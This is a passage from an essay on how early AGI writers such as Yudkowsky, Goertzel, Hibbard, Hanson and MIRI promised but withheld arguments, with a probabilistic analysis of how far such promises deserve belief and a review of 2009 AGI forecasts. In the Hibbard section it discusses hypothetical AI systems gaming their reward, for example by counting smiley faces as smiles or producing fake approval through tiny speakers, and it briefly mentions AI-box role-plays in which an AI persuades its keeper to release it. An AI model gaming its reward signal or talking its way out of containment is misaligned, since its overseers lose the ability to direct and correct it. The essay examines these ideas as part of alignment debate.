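Yudkowsky gave the first two reasons, lack of time and lack of space, in June 2006, after Hibbard complained about a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that he hadn't had time to discuss anything in the chapter in detail. He would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, as his example of a dangerous design, because Hutter had defined it so precisely that he couldn't dodge a criticism by saying he had meant some other algorithm. But explaining AIXI would have taken far too much space.

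Length was a good reason here, because a book chapter has a limit and readers could find Hutter's mathematics elsewhere. Yudkowsky also suggested moving the dispute to web pages and linking to them from a footnote. Web pages have no word limit, so the only problem with a long argument online is the time it takes to write.

Lack of time still keeps people from writing out their arguments, and it is a good reason when they have something more useful to do. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, on how somebody who expects AGI within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." That makes sense for a researcher who doesn't need to persuade anyone. But SIAI wanted people like Goertzel to change what they were building, and writing out the argument was a large part of persuading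 them.

The best-known example of an author giving missing credentials as a reason for not publishing is Yudkowsky's offer to write up timeless decision theory if a university would give him a PhD for it. An author without a degree may well have trouble with journal editors, which can explain why an argument isn't in a journal but not why it wasn't published elsewhere.

### Novamente becomes OpenCog

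Goertzel's company, Novamente, was developing an AGI system called the Novamente Cognition Engine. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from about 2008, calls the engine "proprietary", in contrast to his open-source OpenCog. A company has an obvious reason to keep a design from competitors. It is hard to tell how much this reason mattered to Goertzel, because he usually told the public that books were on the way.

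In December 2004, Goertzel told SL4 that his "Novamente book" had grown into three books. He had 6 of its 29 chapters left to revise before he could send it to the publisher. He reported that most people who had read the drafts were "surprised and at least mildly impressed" that anyone had worked out an AGI design in so much detail. Goertzel (2006) left the technical details of Novamente out of a draft of another book, *The Hidden Pattern*, because he was describing many of them in two books he was writing at the same time. Early the next year, Goertzel (2007) wrote that the real answer to what made Novamente different from other approaches "gets deep into the details". He then gave a philosophical answer, which was that Novamente's designers paid more attention to how things like a self and free will emerge from simpler learning processes.

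For more than two years the public heard how detailed Novamente's design was without seeing the details. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold details, as long as the company accepts that outsiders will discount its claims. A working product can convince people without revealing the design, but Novamente had no human-level machine to show.

The details started to come out in 2008, when Goertzel needed volunteers. In a message that Goertzel (2008) quoted on OpenCog's developer list that May, Joel Pitt said he would keep moving material from Novamente's wiki into OpenCog's documentation, with permission from Cassio Pennachin, a colleague at Novamente. Pitt thought volunteers would give up before contributing anything if the project was too hard to learn. In August, David Hart's *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap* (2008) announced Goertzel's "new design for a thinking machine". That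 summer Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related project. According to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), the most successful students had split off "summer sized chunks" of a hugely ambitious project.

The full design came out in March 2014 under the name CogPrime, nearly ten years after Goertzel had six chapters to go, so this promise counts as written up. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, 2014) sets out the route to AGI. The design is in *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, which a library summary describes as a "detailed blueprint" for a machine with human-level abilities and, ultimately, greater ones. But a very long text can be hard to check. The LessWrong post *[LINK] Engineering General Intelligence (the OpenCog/CogPrime book)* describes the second volume as a 700-page overview, and one reader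 asked for something more like Cliff's Notes.

The published design has not produced the machine it was for. OpenCog's *CogPrime Overview* says that the code implements only part of it. OpenCog's later home page, *The Open Cognition Project*, describes the AtomSpace as the central component, a database that stores knowledge as a network and lets programs search it. The page also offers programmers a long list of "immature and incomplete" projects. Nobody seems to have built a human-level AGI with the AtomSpace, and the systems that have since made AGI look close, such as GPT-4, came from a very different approach. This doesn't show that the design is wrong, because nobody has built all of it. Publishing the design could not settle whether it would think, which people can only find out by building all of it.

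### Goertzel and Pitt on openness

Goertzel came to see openness as a way to make AGI safer. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to make one more likely. A proof of friendliness would need big advances in several branches of mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness, and possibly a formal description of the physical world.

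Four of the nine are about the machine. Its designers should give it the ability to learn ethics, teach it in stages, give it a stable hierarchy of goals, and let it grow up in a supportive community of other AGIs. Most of the others are about the people around it, who should keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, connect the AGI closely to the "Global Brain" (the collective intelligence of people and their networks), seek consensus between people with very different views, and develop ethical theory alongside the software. The ninth is to build advanced AGI sooner, before people who care less about ethics have the technology to rush ahead.

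They preferred open development partly because outside critics can find specific flaws in a public design, which is also why Dai set his standard. They distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that somebody can take over a secret project or leave it for a rival. They answered the objection that terrorists could copy an open AGI by arguing that terrorist groups had made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in public, but conceded that nobody could estimate how far this would hold. Hibbard also wanted an open-source design, because the people running a powerful AI would be strongly tempted to serve their own interests.

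The argument about flaws is good, but openness undermines one of the nine methods. If anyone can copy the code, its makers can keep their own AGI's self-improvement slow but can't stop others from speeding it up in their copies.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

By contrast, MIRI decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", as Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update* (November 2018). Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them.

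MIRI had worried about this before. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, by then a board member, who recalled MIRI trying "paranoidly" to check that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Salamon said MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, so fear may have been another cause of that delay. Yudkowsky also never released the transcripts of his AI-box role-plays, in which he played an AI trying to persuade someone to let it out.

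MIRI's new research aimed to find a replacement for gradient descent that would produce AIs whose workings people could understand and direct. Soares worried that progress on this might also help people build more powerful AI. To show why this was hard to predict, he described two older ideas that MIRI's discoveries might resemble. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, so if a number is between 4 and 9, its square root is between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI could safely publish any discovery like it. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning.

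His other reasons had less to do with how outsiders might use the results. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. A good part of the case for secrecy was also the familiar one about lack of time, since writing up half-formed ideas took a lot of it and did not seem to help many people. Soares compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

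Soares said he expected that not publishing would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism, help people elsewhere and raise money, since donors could see less of what they were paying for. He also said he was explaining his thinking, not offering an argument that would convince any rational person in his position.

Soares still promised one paper, on his solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem. He wrote in a footnote that it would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." MIRI listed it as forthcoming in a fundraising post, along with a paper by Evan Hubinger and four coauthors. Hubinger's paper came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but Soares's does not seem to have appeared.

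Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought it was useful for somebody to try it, if only so others could see the consequences.

Critics of the policy said donors shouldn't support a group merely because its members are clever and say their work is important, since clever people have spent years on pointless projects. They also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to newcomers. Defenders replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work when it was public, and that people could still judge MIRI by what it did publish. That is true, but a donor who judges MIRI that way should give it no credit for the secret work, which took up most of its effort. Donors seem to have been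 more trusting than that. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, so the policy had not driven away its main supporters.

That December, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default. In 2021 and 2022, before it turned to public communication, MIRI wrote up many of its general views on AI risk. MIRI doesn't seem to have formally ended its nondisclosure policy, but MIRI (2024) said it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research, which left less work for the policy to cover.

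Outsiders therefore learned little from Clark's experiment. They found out that the project had failed, but not what MIRI had tried, so they couldn't work out which of Soares's three explanations was right or avoid repeating the same mistakes. There is good reason to keep details secret when they would help somebody do harm. That reason is usually weaker once the work has failed, although a failed attempt to make AI safe could still contain a method for making it more powerful.

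### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Hibbard found out in 2006 that publishing could have drawbacks. In the 2001 version of his design, simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked SIAI for neglecting politics, arguing that corporations and governments would choose the values of the most powerful AIs. In 2004 he published a revised design with nothing hard-wired. The machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, using their agreement as its guide, while a second set of processes learned how to make them happy.

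Yudkowsky's draft chapter quoted the 2001 version and used the smiley-face example from the CEV essay against it. When Hibbard objected, Yudkowsky explained that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his in a peer-reviewed journal. The book's editors had asked for quotations from particular people. The others had mostly put forward their ideas in conversation or on mailing lists, and people don't expect to answer for an email written in thirty minutes as they would for a journal article.

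In his public *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He repeated his objection that a superintelligent AI would not mistake a smiley face for a human face. He added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a broad framework in which a machine learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, with the primitive neural network in the story about the tanks.

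On 12 June, Yudkowsky replied that any AI could tell the two kinds of face apart, and that the hard part was getting it to sort them as its makers intended. He imagined training a machine on 15 examples, with three human smiles marked as good and a dozen animals and vehicles marked as bad. The machine is then shown 18 new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. It could count only the human smiles as good, or the smiley faces as well, and either would fit its training. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the 18 new things, and the old examples alone don't rule out any of them. The result depends on how the machine generalises, and a cleverer machine won't necessarily generalise the way people want. He thought Hibbard's 2004 design had the same problem, because the machine might get its agreement from tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

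Yudkowsky was right about this. Hibbard had pointed out that even simple networks can learn to distinguish smiley faces from people, but that only helps if the programmers think of smiley faces in advance. However, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world, and his example only shows that it might.

Hibbard had asked for either a general demonstration or a test against a stronger version of his idea, in which the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any human and keeps relearning as people change. It also gives more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, and counts dead people as maximally unhappy so that it has no reason to kill miserable people. Yudkowsky compared these changes to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. He said that he and Hibbard disagreed partly because they had different models of intelligence, that his own was very difficult to explain,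 and that he might not have time to discuss the technical dispute at length. He was therefore relying partly on a theory he had not explained while holding Hibbard to a published paragraph.

Yudkowsky had a fair reason for quoting Hibbard's published work, since building a chapter around somebody's hasty email would have been worse. But this rewarded people who hadn't published. If two researchers had the same bad idea and only one put it in a journal, only that one would be named in a book. Being hard to understand also protected authors from being quoted. Yudkowsky left out AIXI, the most precise proposal he knew of, because it was too technical. He kept Hibbard's 2001 passage even after Hibbard disowned it, partly because the 2004 paper had no paragraph that outsiders would find as clear.

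The harm from publishing was limited, though. Hibbard had already corrected the hard-wired part of his proposal in print, and in June 2006 he repudiated it explicitly. Yudkowsky offered to mention the newer design in a footnote and to link to Hibbard's reply. He said he wouldn't like it if somebody quoted his own *Creating Friendly AI* as an example of what not to do, but they would be entitled to because he had published it. He could not think offhand of a single positive proposal in it that he still considered correct. The criticism did not shut Hibbard out of the field either, since SIAI had made him a research associate by 2012.

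### Hanson asks for articles

Hanson had tried to change the Extropians' habits before SL4 existed. In 1998, he invited 34 people to comment on the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a singularity, a point beyond which superhuman intelligence makes the future very hard to predict. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), 13 of them did. Vinge replied, and the list discussed the results for two weeks. This was a reasonable response to a personal invitation with a definite topic, but the list's ordinary debates had no such invitations or definite topics.

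The following January, in *Papers vs. Email & Books*, Hanson (1999) suggested a natural order for developing a new idea: talk it over by telephone, try a short post, write papers that cite and answer each other once the email discussion goes stale, and start a book only when papers become too short. He thought the regulars either stayed at the email stage or jumped straight to books, which read like one person's private vision and rarely cited anybody. He warned that outsiders who saw only short posts might conclude that nobody took the ideas seriously, or that those who had tried to work them out had found they were "all bunk".

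In March, Billy Brown (1999) offered in *META: Frequently Debated Topics* to turn a few of the list's recurring arguments into web pages if the others could agree on which ones. By June the list was fighting over guns, and in *Please write articles!* Hanson (1999) repeated his request more sharply, asking whether readers were better off with thousands of angry messages or a few dozen articles that people had spent days revising. To anyone who pleaded lack of time, he answered that they had found enough of it to flood the list with posts. This answer is a little unfair, because people can write a message in ten spare minutes but not an article, though it works well against those who had been making the same argument for years.

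The replies were mixed. J. R. Molloy joked that people can sometimes summarise their thoughts in a few lines. Peter McCluskey said he was working on software that might help and hoped to post a description "in a few days", another small promise of future writing. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, liked Hanson's idea. In *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, More (1999) recalled that the institute used to have a separate list for essays and suggested reviving it. The lapse of that earlier list suggests that the Extropians needed more than a place to post finished essays.

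McCluskey thought it odd for an economist to appeal to people's altruism. He guessed that people join flame wars to prove their loyalty to a group and to show its other members what would happen if they wavered. Hanson found this plausible. If McCluskey was right, an article would have been a poor substitute for a flame war, since it takes longer to write and shows less about whose side the author is on. Hanson had also promised readers that even a bad article would be useful because it would show more clearly how little its author understood, which gave the author little reason to write one.

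## How much should a promised argument change a reader's mind?

Readers waiting for a promised argument had to decide what to believe before they could read it. They had only the author's word that a good argument existed, which is a form of testimony. How much that testimony counts depends on who made the promise and how long ago.

### A formula for promises

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Any other argument is flawed, including one that the author only imagines having. After a promise and some years of silence,

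odds that the argument is sound = prior odds × r × exp(−(a − b)t)

The prior odds are those the reader would have given before hearing the promise. People with sound arguments are r times as likely to announce them as people with flawed ones. If authors write up sound arguments at a constant yearly rate a and flawed ones at a constant yearly rate b, the chance that an argument is still unwritten after t years of silence is exp(−at) if it is sound and exp(−bt) if it is flawed. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the last part of the formula.

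Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, so the prior odds are 1:1, and r is 2. The promise raises the odds to 2:1, a 67% chance that the argument is sound. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, perhaps because people who try to write out a flawed argument often notice the flaw and give up. After five years, 22% of sound arguments would still be unwritten, compared with 61% of flawed ones. If this argument is still unwritten then, the chance that it is sound has fallen to about 42%.

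If the conclusion would still have a 30% chance of being true without a sound argument, belief in it starts at 65%, rises to about 77% with the promise and falls to 60% after the five years. Belief returns to its starting level after about three and a half years of silence, and from then on the reader should be more doubtful than if the author had never mentioned an argument. But belief in the conclusion can't fall below 30%, because losing one argument for a claim doesn't refute it.

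In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn describe a real case of this. In 1973, the respected mathematicians Dobrushin and Minlos announced a proof that phase transitions (abrupt changes like water freezing) occur in relativistic quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues had been working on the same problem. After two years with no sign of the promised proof, they returned to the problem and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years later, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement. Anyone who had come to doubt their promised proof was right, even though its conclusion was true.

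Nobody seems to have measured r, a or b for people who wrote about AGI. Nearly all the articles on Muehlhauser's 2012 list were delivered, which is some evidence of how often authors finish what they announce. But how much silence should change a reader's mind depends on the difference between a and b, which can't be estimated from a list of finished articles. The value of r might even be less than 1. Somebody with a complete argument can simply post it, so people who announce arguments without posting them may be less likely than average to have good ones.

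### When silence means nothing, or counts in favour

The same promise and the same five years can lead to very different beliefs, depending on the two rates:

| Yearly write-up rate, sound arguments | Yearly write-up rate, flawed arguments | Chance the argument is sound | Chance the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 42% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 84% | 89% |

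In the middle row, a equals b, so silence should not change a reader's mind. This happens when the cause of the delay is unrelated to the quality of the argument. Muehlhauser had an institute to run, which would have been about as likely to keep him from finishing a good series on metaethics as a bad one. Authors also forget old promises or lose interest in them, so both rates probably fall towards zero eventually, and a reader learns much less from the fifteenth year of silence than from the second.

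An argument can be sound even after a fairly long silence. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (Atiyah and colleagues, 1994), a set of replies to Jaffe and Quinn, the algebraist Saunders Mac Lane cited a long 1988 article in which two mathematicians completed the proofs of results they had been announcing since 1980. If *a* is 0.3, about 9% of sound arguments would take more than eight years.

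In the bottom row, authors suppress sound arguments and publish flawed ones, so silence counts in the argument's favour. This can happen in practice. A chemist who finds an easy way to make nerve gas has a reason to keep quiet, and a chemist whose recipe doesn't work has less reason to. So if a chemist claims to have a recipe but doesn't publish it, a reader who knows this should find the claim a little more credible because of the silence.

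This reasoning is very easy to abuse because it lets belief grow for as long as nobody shows any evidence. With the rates in the bottom row, a reader would be 98% sure after fifteen years that an argument they had never seen was sound. Supporters can also adopt the reasoning after an ordinary delay has become embarrassing.

If silence makes an argument more likely to be sound, then news that the author is about to publish it has to make it less likely to be sound, even before anyone has read it. With these rates, the odds that it is sound should drop to a third of what they were. Supporters who would be encouraged by that news don't believe that authors are suppressing the sound arguments. A reader should want independent evidence that the author releases failures and holds back successes. MIRI's 2018 policy isn't such evidence, because it kept most results private whether or not they worked,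 which puts both publication rates close to zero.

### Argument and authority

Until a promised argument appears, readers can only judge its author. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (December 2007), Yudkowsky explained why this is a poor substitute for judging the argument itself. He imagined Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each making a surprising claim about rocks. A listener reasonably gives Barry's claim a 90% probability and Charles's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the listener can follow them and check the references, Barry has at best a minor advantage.

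Yudkowsky derived this from a diagram of causes. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. The expert's belief is therefore connected to the truth only through the arguments. He compared this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. If all you know is that it's night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it's also night changes nothing. In the same way,

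P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the expert's opinion, but this holds only for a reader who knows the whole argument and is competent to judge it. While the argument is missing, the author's reputation is the main evidence. In 2009, Yudkowsky told readers they could infer from past experience that he wasn't bluffing about timeless decision theory. This was a legitimate kind of evidence, but by his own reasoning a full write-up would have made it nearly worthless.

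Yudkowsky admitted that authority always carries some weight, since an expert is more likely to know about opposing evidence. Hanson raised a bigger difficulty in the comments. People seldom give full technical arguments to readers who can follow them, and the arguments they do give are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly evaluate an argument usually still trust authority too much. A commenter in 2024 thought that many people now trust it too little. Popular cranks win debates because their listeners overestimate how much they understand, and one missed flaw can ruin an argument. So a reader who has seen half of an argument should be wary of feeling that they have checked it.

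### Depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defended trust in experts more strongly. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and argued that such a belief is rational if he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for it. He also argued that a layman who insists on thinking everything through alone will end up with cruder beliefs. Experts also rely on one another within their own fields. One physics paper he discusses had 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in it.

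Hardwig's argument seems to support believing a promise, since the reader can't see the physicists' evidence either. But he added that a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, different people built the equipment, collected the data and analysed them, and the team met to argue about the analysis. A layman who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but often only the author has seen a promised argument, so a doubtful reader has nobody else to ask.

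Hardwig thought a layman could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, or who won't admit a mistake for fear of losing status. Experts need to worry less about each other's motives, because they can test each other's arguments. They lose this advantage when an argument hasn't been written down. Goertzel knew far more about AGI than most of SIAI's donors, but he couldn't check an unwritten argument any better than they could.

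It was also unclear who the experts were. Hardwig counts people as experts because they have inquired long and systematically, and he expects them to be right more often where that sort of inquiry works. Before 2012 nobody had built an AGI, so nobody knew whether years of thinking about one improved people's predictions. People who had thought about it for years, such as Goertzel, Hanson and Yudkowsky, disagreed. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief if possible.

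### Proofs that need no trust

Mathematicians try to avoid this sort of dependence in their published work. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran explained how by asking why they don't accept a very reliable test for prime numbers as a proof, even though they accept huge proofs that are much more likely to contain a mistake. The test runs a quick calculation with smaller numbers chosen at random. If the number being tested isn't prime, the calculation will show this for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers, so the number has less than a one in a million chance of passing ten tries.

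Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, suggests that the trouble with a probabilistic proof is that readers have to trust its author. If the proof says a number is prime because it passed a test using ten randomly chosen numbers, the author might have searched for ten that let a composite number pass. Easwaran calls an ordinary proof transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, even if they think the author is a fool or a liar. A sketch can be transferable too, if experts can fill in the gaps.

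Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, argues that the prime test meets any suitable version of the requirement. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, thinks the requirement is too strict, because mathematicians accept some proofs with serious mistakes if experts could repair them with existing methods. Neither objection is a reason to accept a promised argument, which gives readers no steps to consider or repair.

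Easwaran was describing what mathematicians do, and he left open whether they should. Scientists work without transferability, since their readers have to trust that the experiment was done, but they describe their methods so that others can repeat it. Easwaran thought that some philosophical papers are transferable, because a reader who shares the author's judgement about an example needs nothing else from the author. Many of the disputed claims about AGI were also philosophical. An argument that a curious machine would choose compassion doesn't depend on experiments, so its author could have published all of it.

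### Do announcements keep other people away?

Jaffe and Quinn complained mainly about how announcing a proof without publishing it affects other researchers. Their best-known target was William Thurston, who had conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces have a certain geometric structure and had announced a proof for a large class of them called Haken manifolds. They wrote that he never fully published the proof, and that for many people "this unredeemed claim became a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

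Jaffe and Quinn blamed the way mathematicians assign credit. Someone who proves a conjecture becomes famous, while someone who fills in the details of another person's theorem gets very little credit, even if the work is the same. So once a famous mathematician has claimed a theorem, others stay away, and the missing proof may not appear for many years. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to call unproved results conjectures and to leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves them. They also wanted journals to stop publishing research announcements unless a full paper had already been accepted.

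In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston (1994) replied that he did have a proof, had checked it carefully, and had never had trouble backing up his claims. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people now quote the essay as a general account of how mathematics works and often forget that he was defending himself. He had already sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and readers told him that their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. Some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true.

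Thurston also described how, as a young man, he quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising each other not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he concentrated on teaching his way of thinking and was slow to publish proofs. He thought this had left room for others to earn credit, and some of them found new proofs of his theorem.

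The history of foliations is good evidence that published proofs can drive people away too, but that doesn't make promised proofs harmless. Thurston blamed papers that were hard to learn from and the shortage of credit left for others, and the second is also Jaffe and Quinn's explanation. A promised proof can put people off without giving them a theorem they can check and build on, which a published proof at least offers in return for the lost credit.

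This effect was probably weaker on the AGI lists, where no journals allocated credit. Yudkowsky's unpublished decision theory did not deter Dai, who built his own. But Yudkowsky did discourage work more directly when he asked Adrian Tymes to hold off writing code for Flare.

Several of the 1994 replies discussed who suffers most from unproved claims. The historian Jeremy Gray wrote in the *Responses* that people far from the main centres don't know how heavily the experts discount a claim. Jaffe and Quinn (1994) agreed in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, adding that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston could get by on informal conversation but most people rely on what is in print. The readers who told Goertzel that SIAI had "proved" its case against OpenCog were in much the same position.

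Thurston had offered Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem as an example of experts rightly trusting an argument before they had checked the details. Jaffe and Quinn answered that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. The experts had been right that the theorem was true but too confident in the argument. They found the gap because Wiles had written the proof down and given it to referees.

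### The case for giving credit

Thurston's colleagues had good reasons for accepting his theorem early. He had a long record of being right, he had explained the proof to experts who then vouched for it, and much of the supporting material was already circulating. Such evidence justifies giving a promised argument more weight than a stranger's promise would get.

Track record can matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten of an author's earlier promised arguments turned out to be sound. The reader can then start at odds of 9:1, and even after five years without publication, at the rates in the first example, the chance that the new argument is sound is about 77%. But the count has to include the promises the author never kept, and it has to measure the relevant skill, which here is making sound arguments. Easwaran repeats a friend's remark that the logician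 Boris Zilber is "everywhere locally wrong but globally right", because his conjectures turn out to be false but lead people to good theorems. That record gives mathematicians an excellent reason to work on Zilber's next conjecture, but little reason to believe it.

Publishing part of an argument helps if that part could have failed. In 1954 Andrei Kolmogorov announced a theorem about the stability of systems such as planetary orbits and outlined the argument. Readers at the time generally thought the outline insufficient to reconstruct a proof, though in retrospect it touched on the main ideas. An author who shows the easy steps and withholds the hard one deserves much less credit. If nine steps of an argument are certain and the tenth has an even chance of being right, so does the whole argument. CEV has this problem because it lacked its central step.

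An author can also make silence more informative by setting a date for the promised argument. Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist, proposed in the *Responses* that papers without full proofs should carry labels. One label would mean that the proofs were written and available on request, another that the author would write them by a stated date, and another that the author didn't plan to write them but would help anyone who wanted to. A reader who saw the second label would have little reason to worry about missing proofs until the date had passed.

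Short of publication, the best evidence for a promised argument is someone else's reconstruction of it. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser proved versions of Kolmogorov's theorem in 1959 and 1962. D'Alessandro notes that Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, were also more of a sketch than a full proof. Several groups spent years filling the gaps and correcting mistakes. They found nothing that Perelman's own methods couldn't fix, and he kept the credit.

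Once someone publishes a reconstruction of a promised argument, readers can judge the conclusion by the reconstruction instead of trusting the person who made the promise. They have more reason to believe that this person had the argument all along if the reconstruction closely matches what was promised and the original hints supplied much of it. In his 1799 dissertation, Carl Friedrich Gauss left a gap in a proof about the roots of equations. He wrote that nobody doubted the missing step, and that he intended to demonstrate it on another occasion if anybody wanted. According to Morris Hirsch in the *Responses*, the gap was still there when Gauss returned to the proof fifty years later, and mathematicians filled it only in 1920. Gauss was right about the step, but readers can't tell from the 1920 proof whether he ever had a proof of his own.

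## Did the habit make the field's beliefs less accurate?

Gauss turned out to be right about a step he never proved, and people who wrote about AGI may also have been right about things they never argued for in print. So we can't tell from a list of missing arguments how accurate the writers were. To find out, somebody would have to score forecasts with dates and probabilities against what happened. They would need many forecasts, because someone who claims to be 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten forecasts right.

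Showing that promised arguments made the field's beliefs less accurate would also require a comparison group, such as similar people who had published their reasons and made forecasts on similar questions.

Very few predictions from before 2012 can be scored for accuracy. Loosemore wrote that thinking machines would "inevitably" be conscious, and Salamon reportedly said that an AGI without a theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, but neither gave a date. Experts were asked for dates in surveys, but there were few of these. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, looked for earlier surveys to compare with their own. The oldest they list is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, and the next is a 2006 vote by an audience at Dartmouth College, in which 41% said it would take computers more than 50 years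 to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said it would never happen.

### What people at the AGI conference expected

The best early survey of people who wanted to build AGI comes from the second AGI conference, in March 2009. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 participants. Ben Goertzel, who chaired the conference, wrote the paper with his father, Ted, and Baum. Eleven of the participants worked or studied at universities, most of the others did research in companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research at the time.

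The participants gave dates by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching four milestones. The table shows the median dates for a 50% chance.

| Milestone | Median date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade exam (for nine-year-olds) | 2030 | Passed years ago |
| Passing the Turing test | 2040 | Passed in a five-minute version in 2025 |
| Nobel-quality scientific work | 2045 | Arguably reached |
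| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | Not reached across the board |

In the Turing test, a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when participants in the 2009 survey asked, the organizers told them to think of a one-hour test, since a chatbot might pass a short one with tricks. So the 2025 result isn't quite the event the participants were forecasting.

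The medians still look late, but not absurdly late. The typical participant gave the Turing test a 10% chance of being passed by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Linear interpolation between the first two dates gives about a 20% chance by 2025, and events with a 20% chance happen fairly often. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models would also bring several of the four milestones forward together, so they aren't four independent tests.

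Most people who commented on the survey worried about the opposite error. AI Impacts thought the conference probably attracted people who were optimistic about when AGI would arrive, and there was some evidence for this. In Müller and Bostrom's later survey, 64% of the people approached at an AGI conference replied, compared with 31% overall, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that this group typically gave earlier dates than everyone else. But the supposedly cautious machine-learning researchers have done worse so far, because their forecasts moved later, which was the wrong direction given what AI could do by 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers who had answered an earlier survey were asked again in 2019, their combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076.

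The 2009 participants did worse on how AGI would come about. A strong majority preferred designs that integrate many techniques over any single technique, and no technique on the list, which included neural networks, had more than a few strong supporters. Most also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would speed up progress much. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a magazine summary of the results, reports that some participants worried scholars would "focus on making money and administration" instead of research. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and much of the progress has come from training ever larger neural networks.

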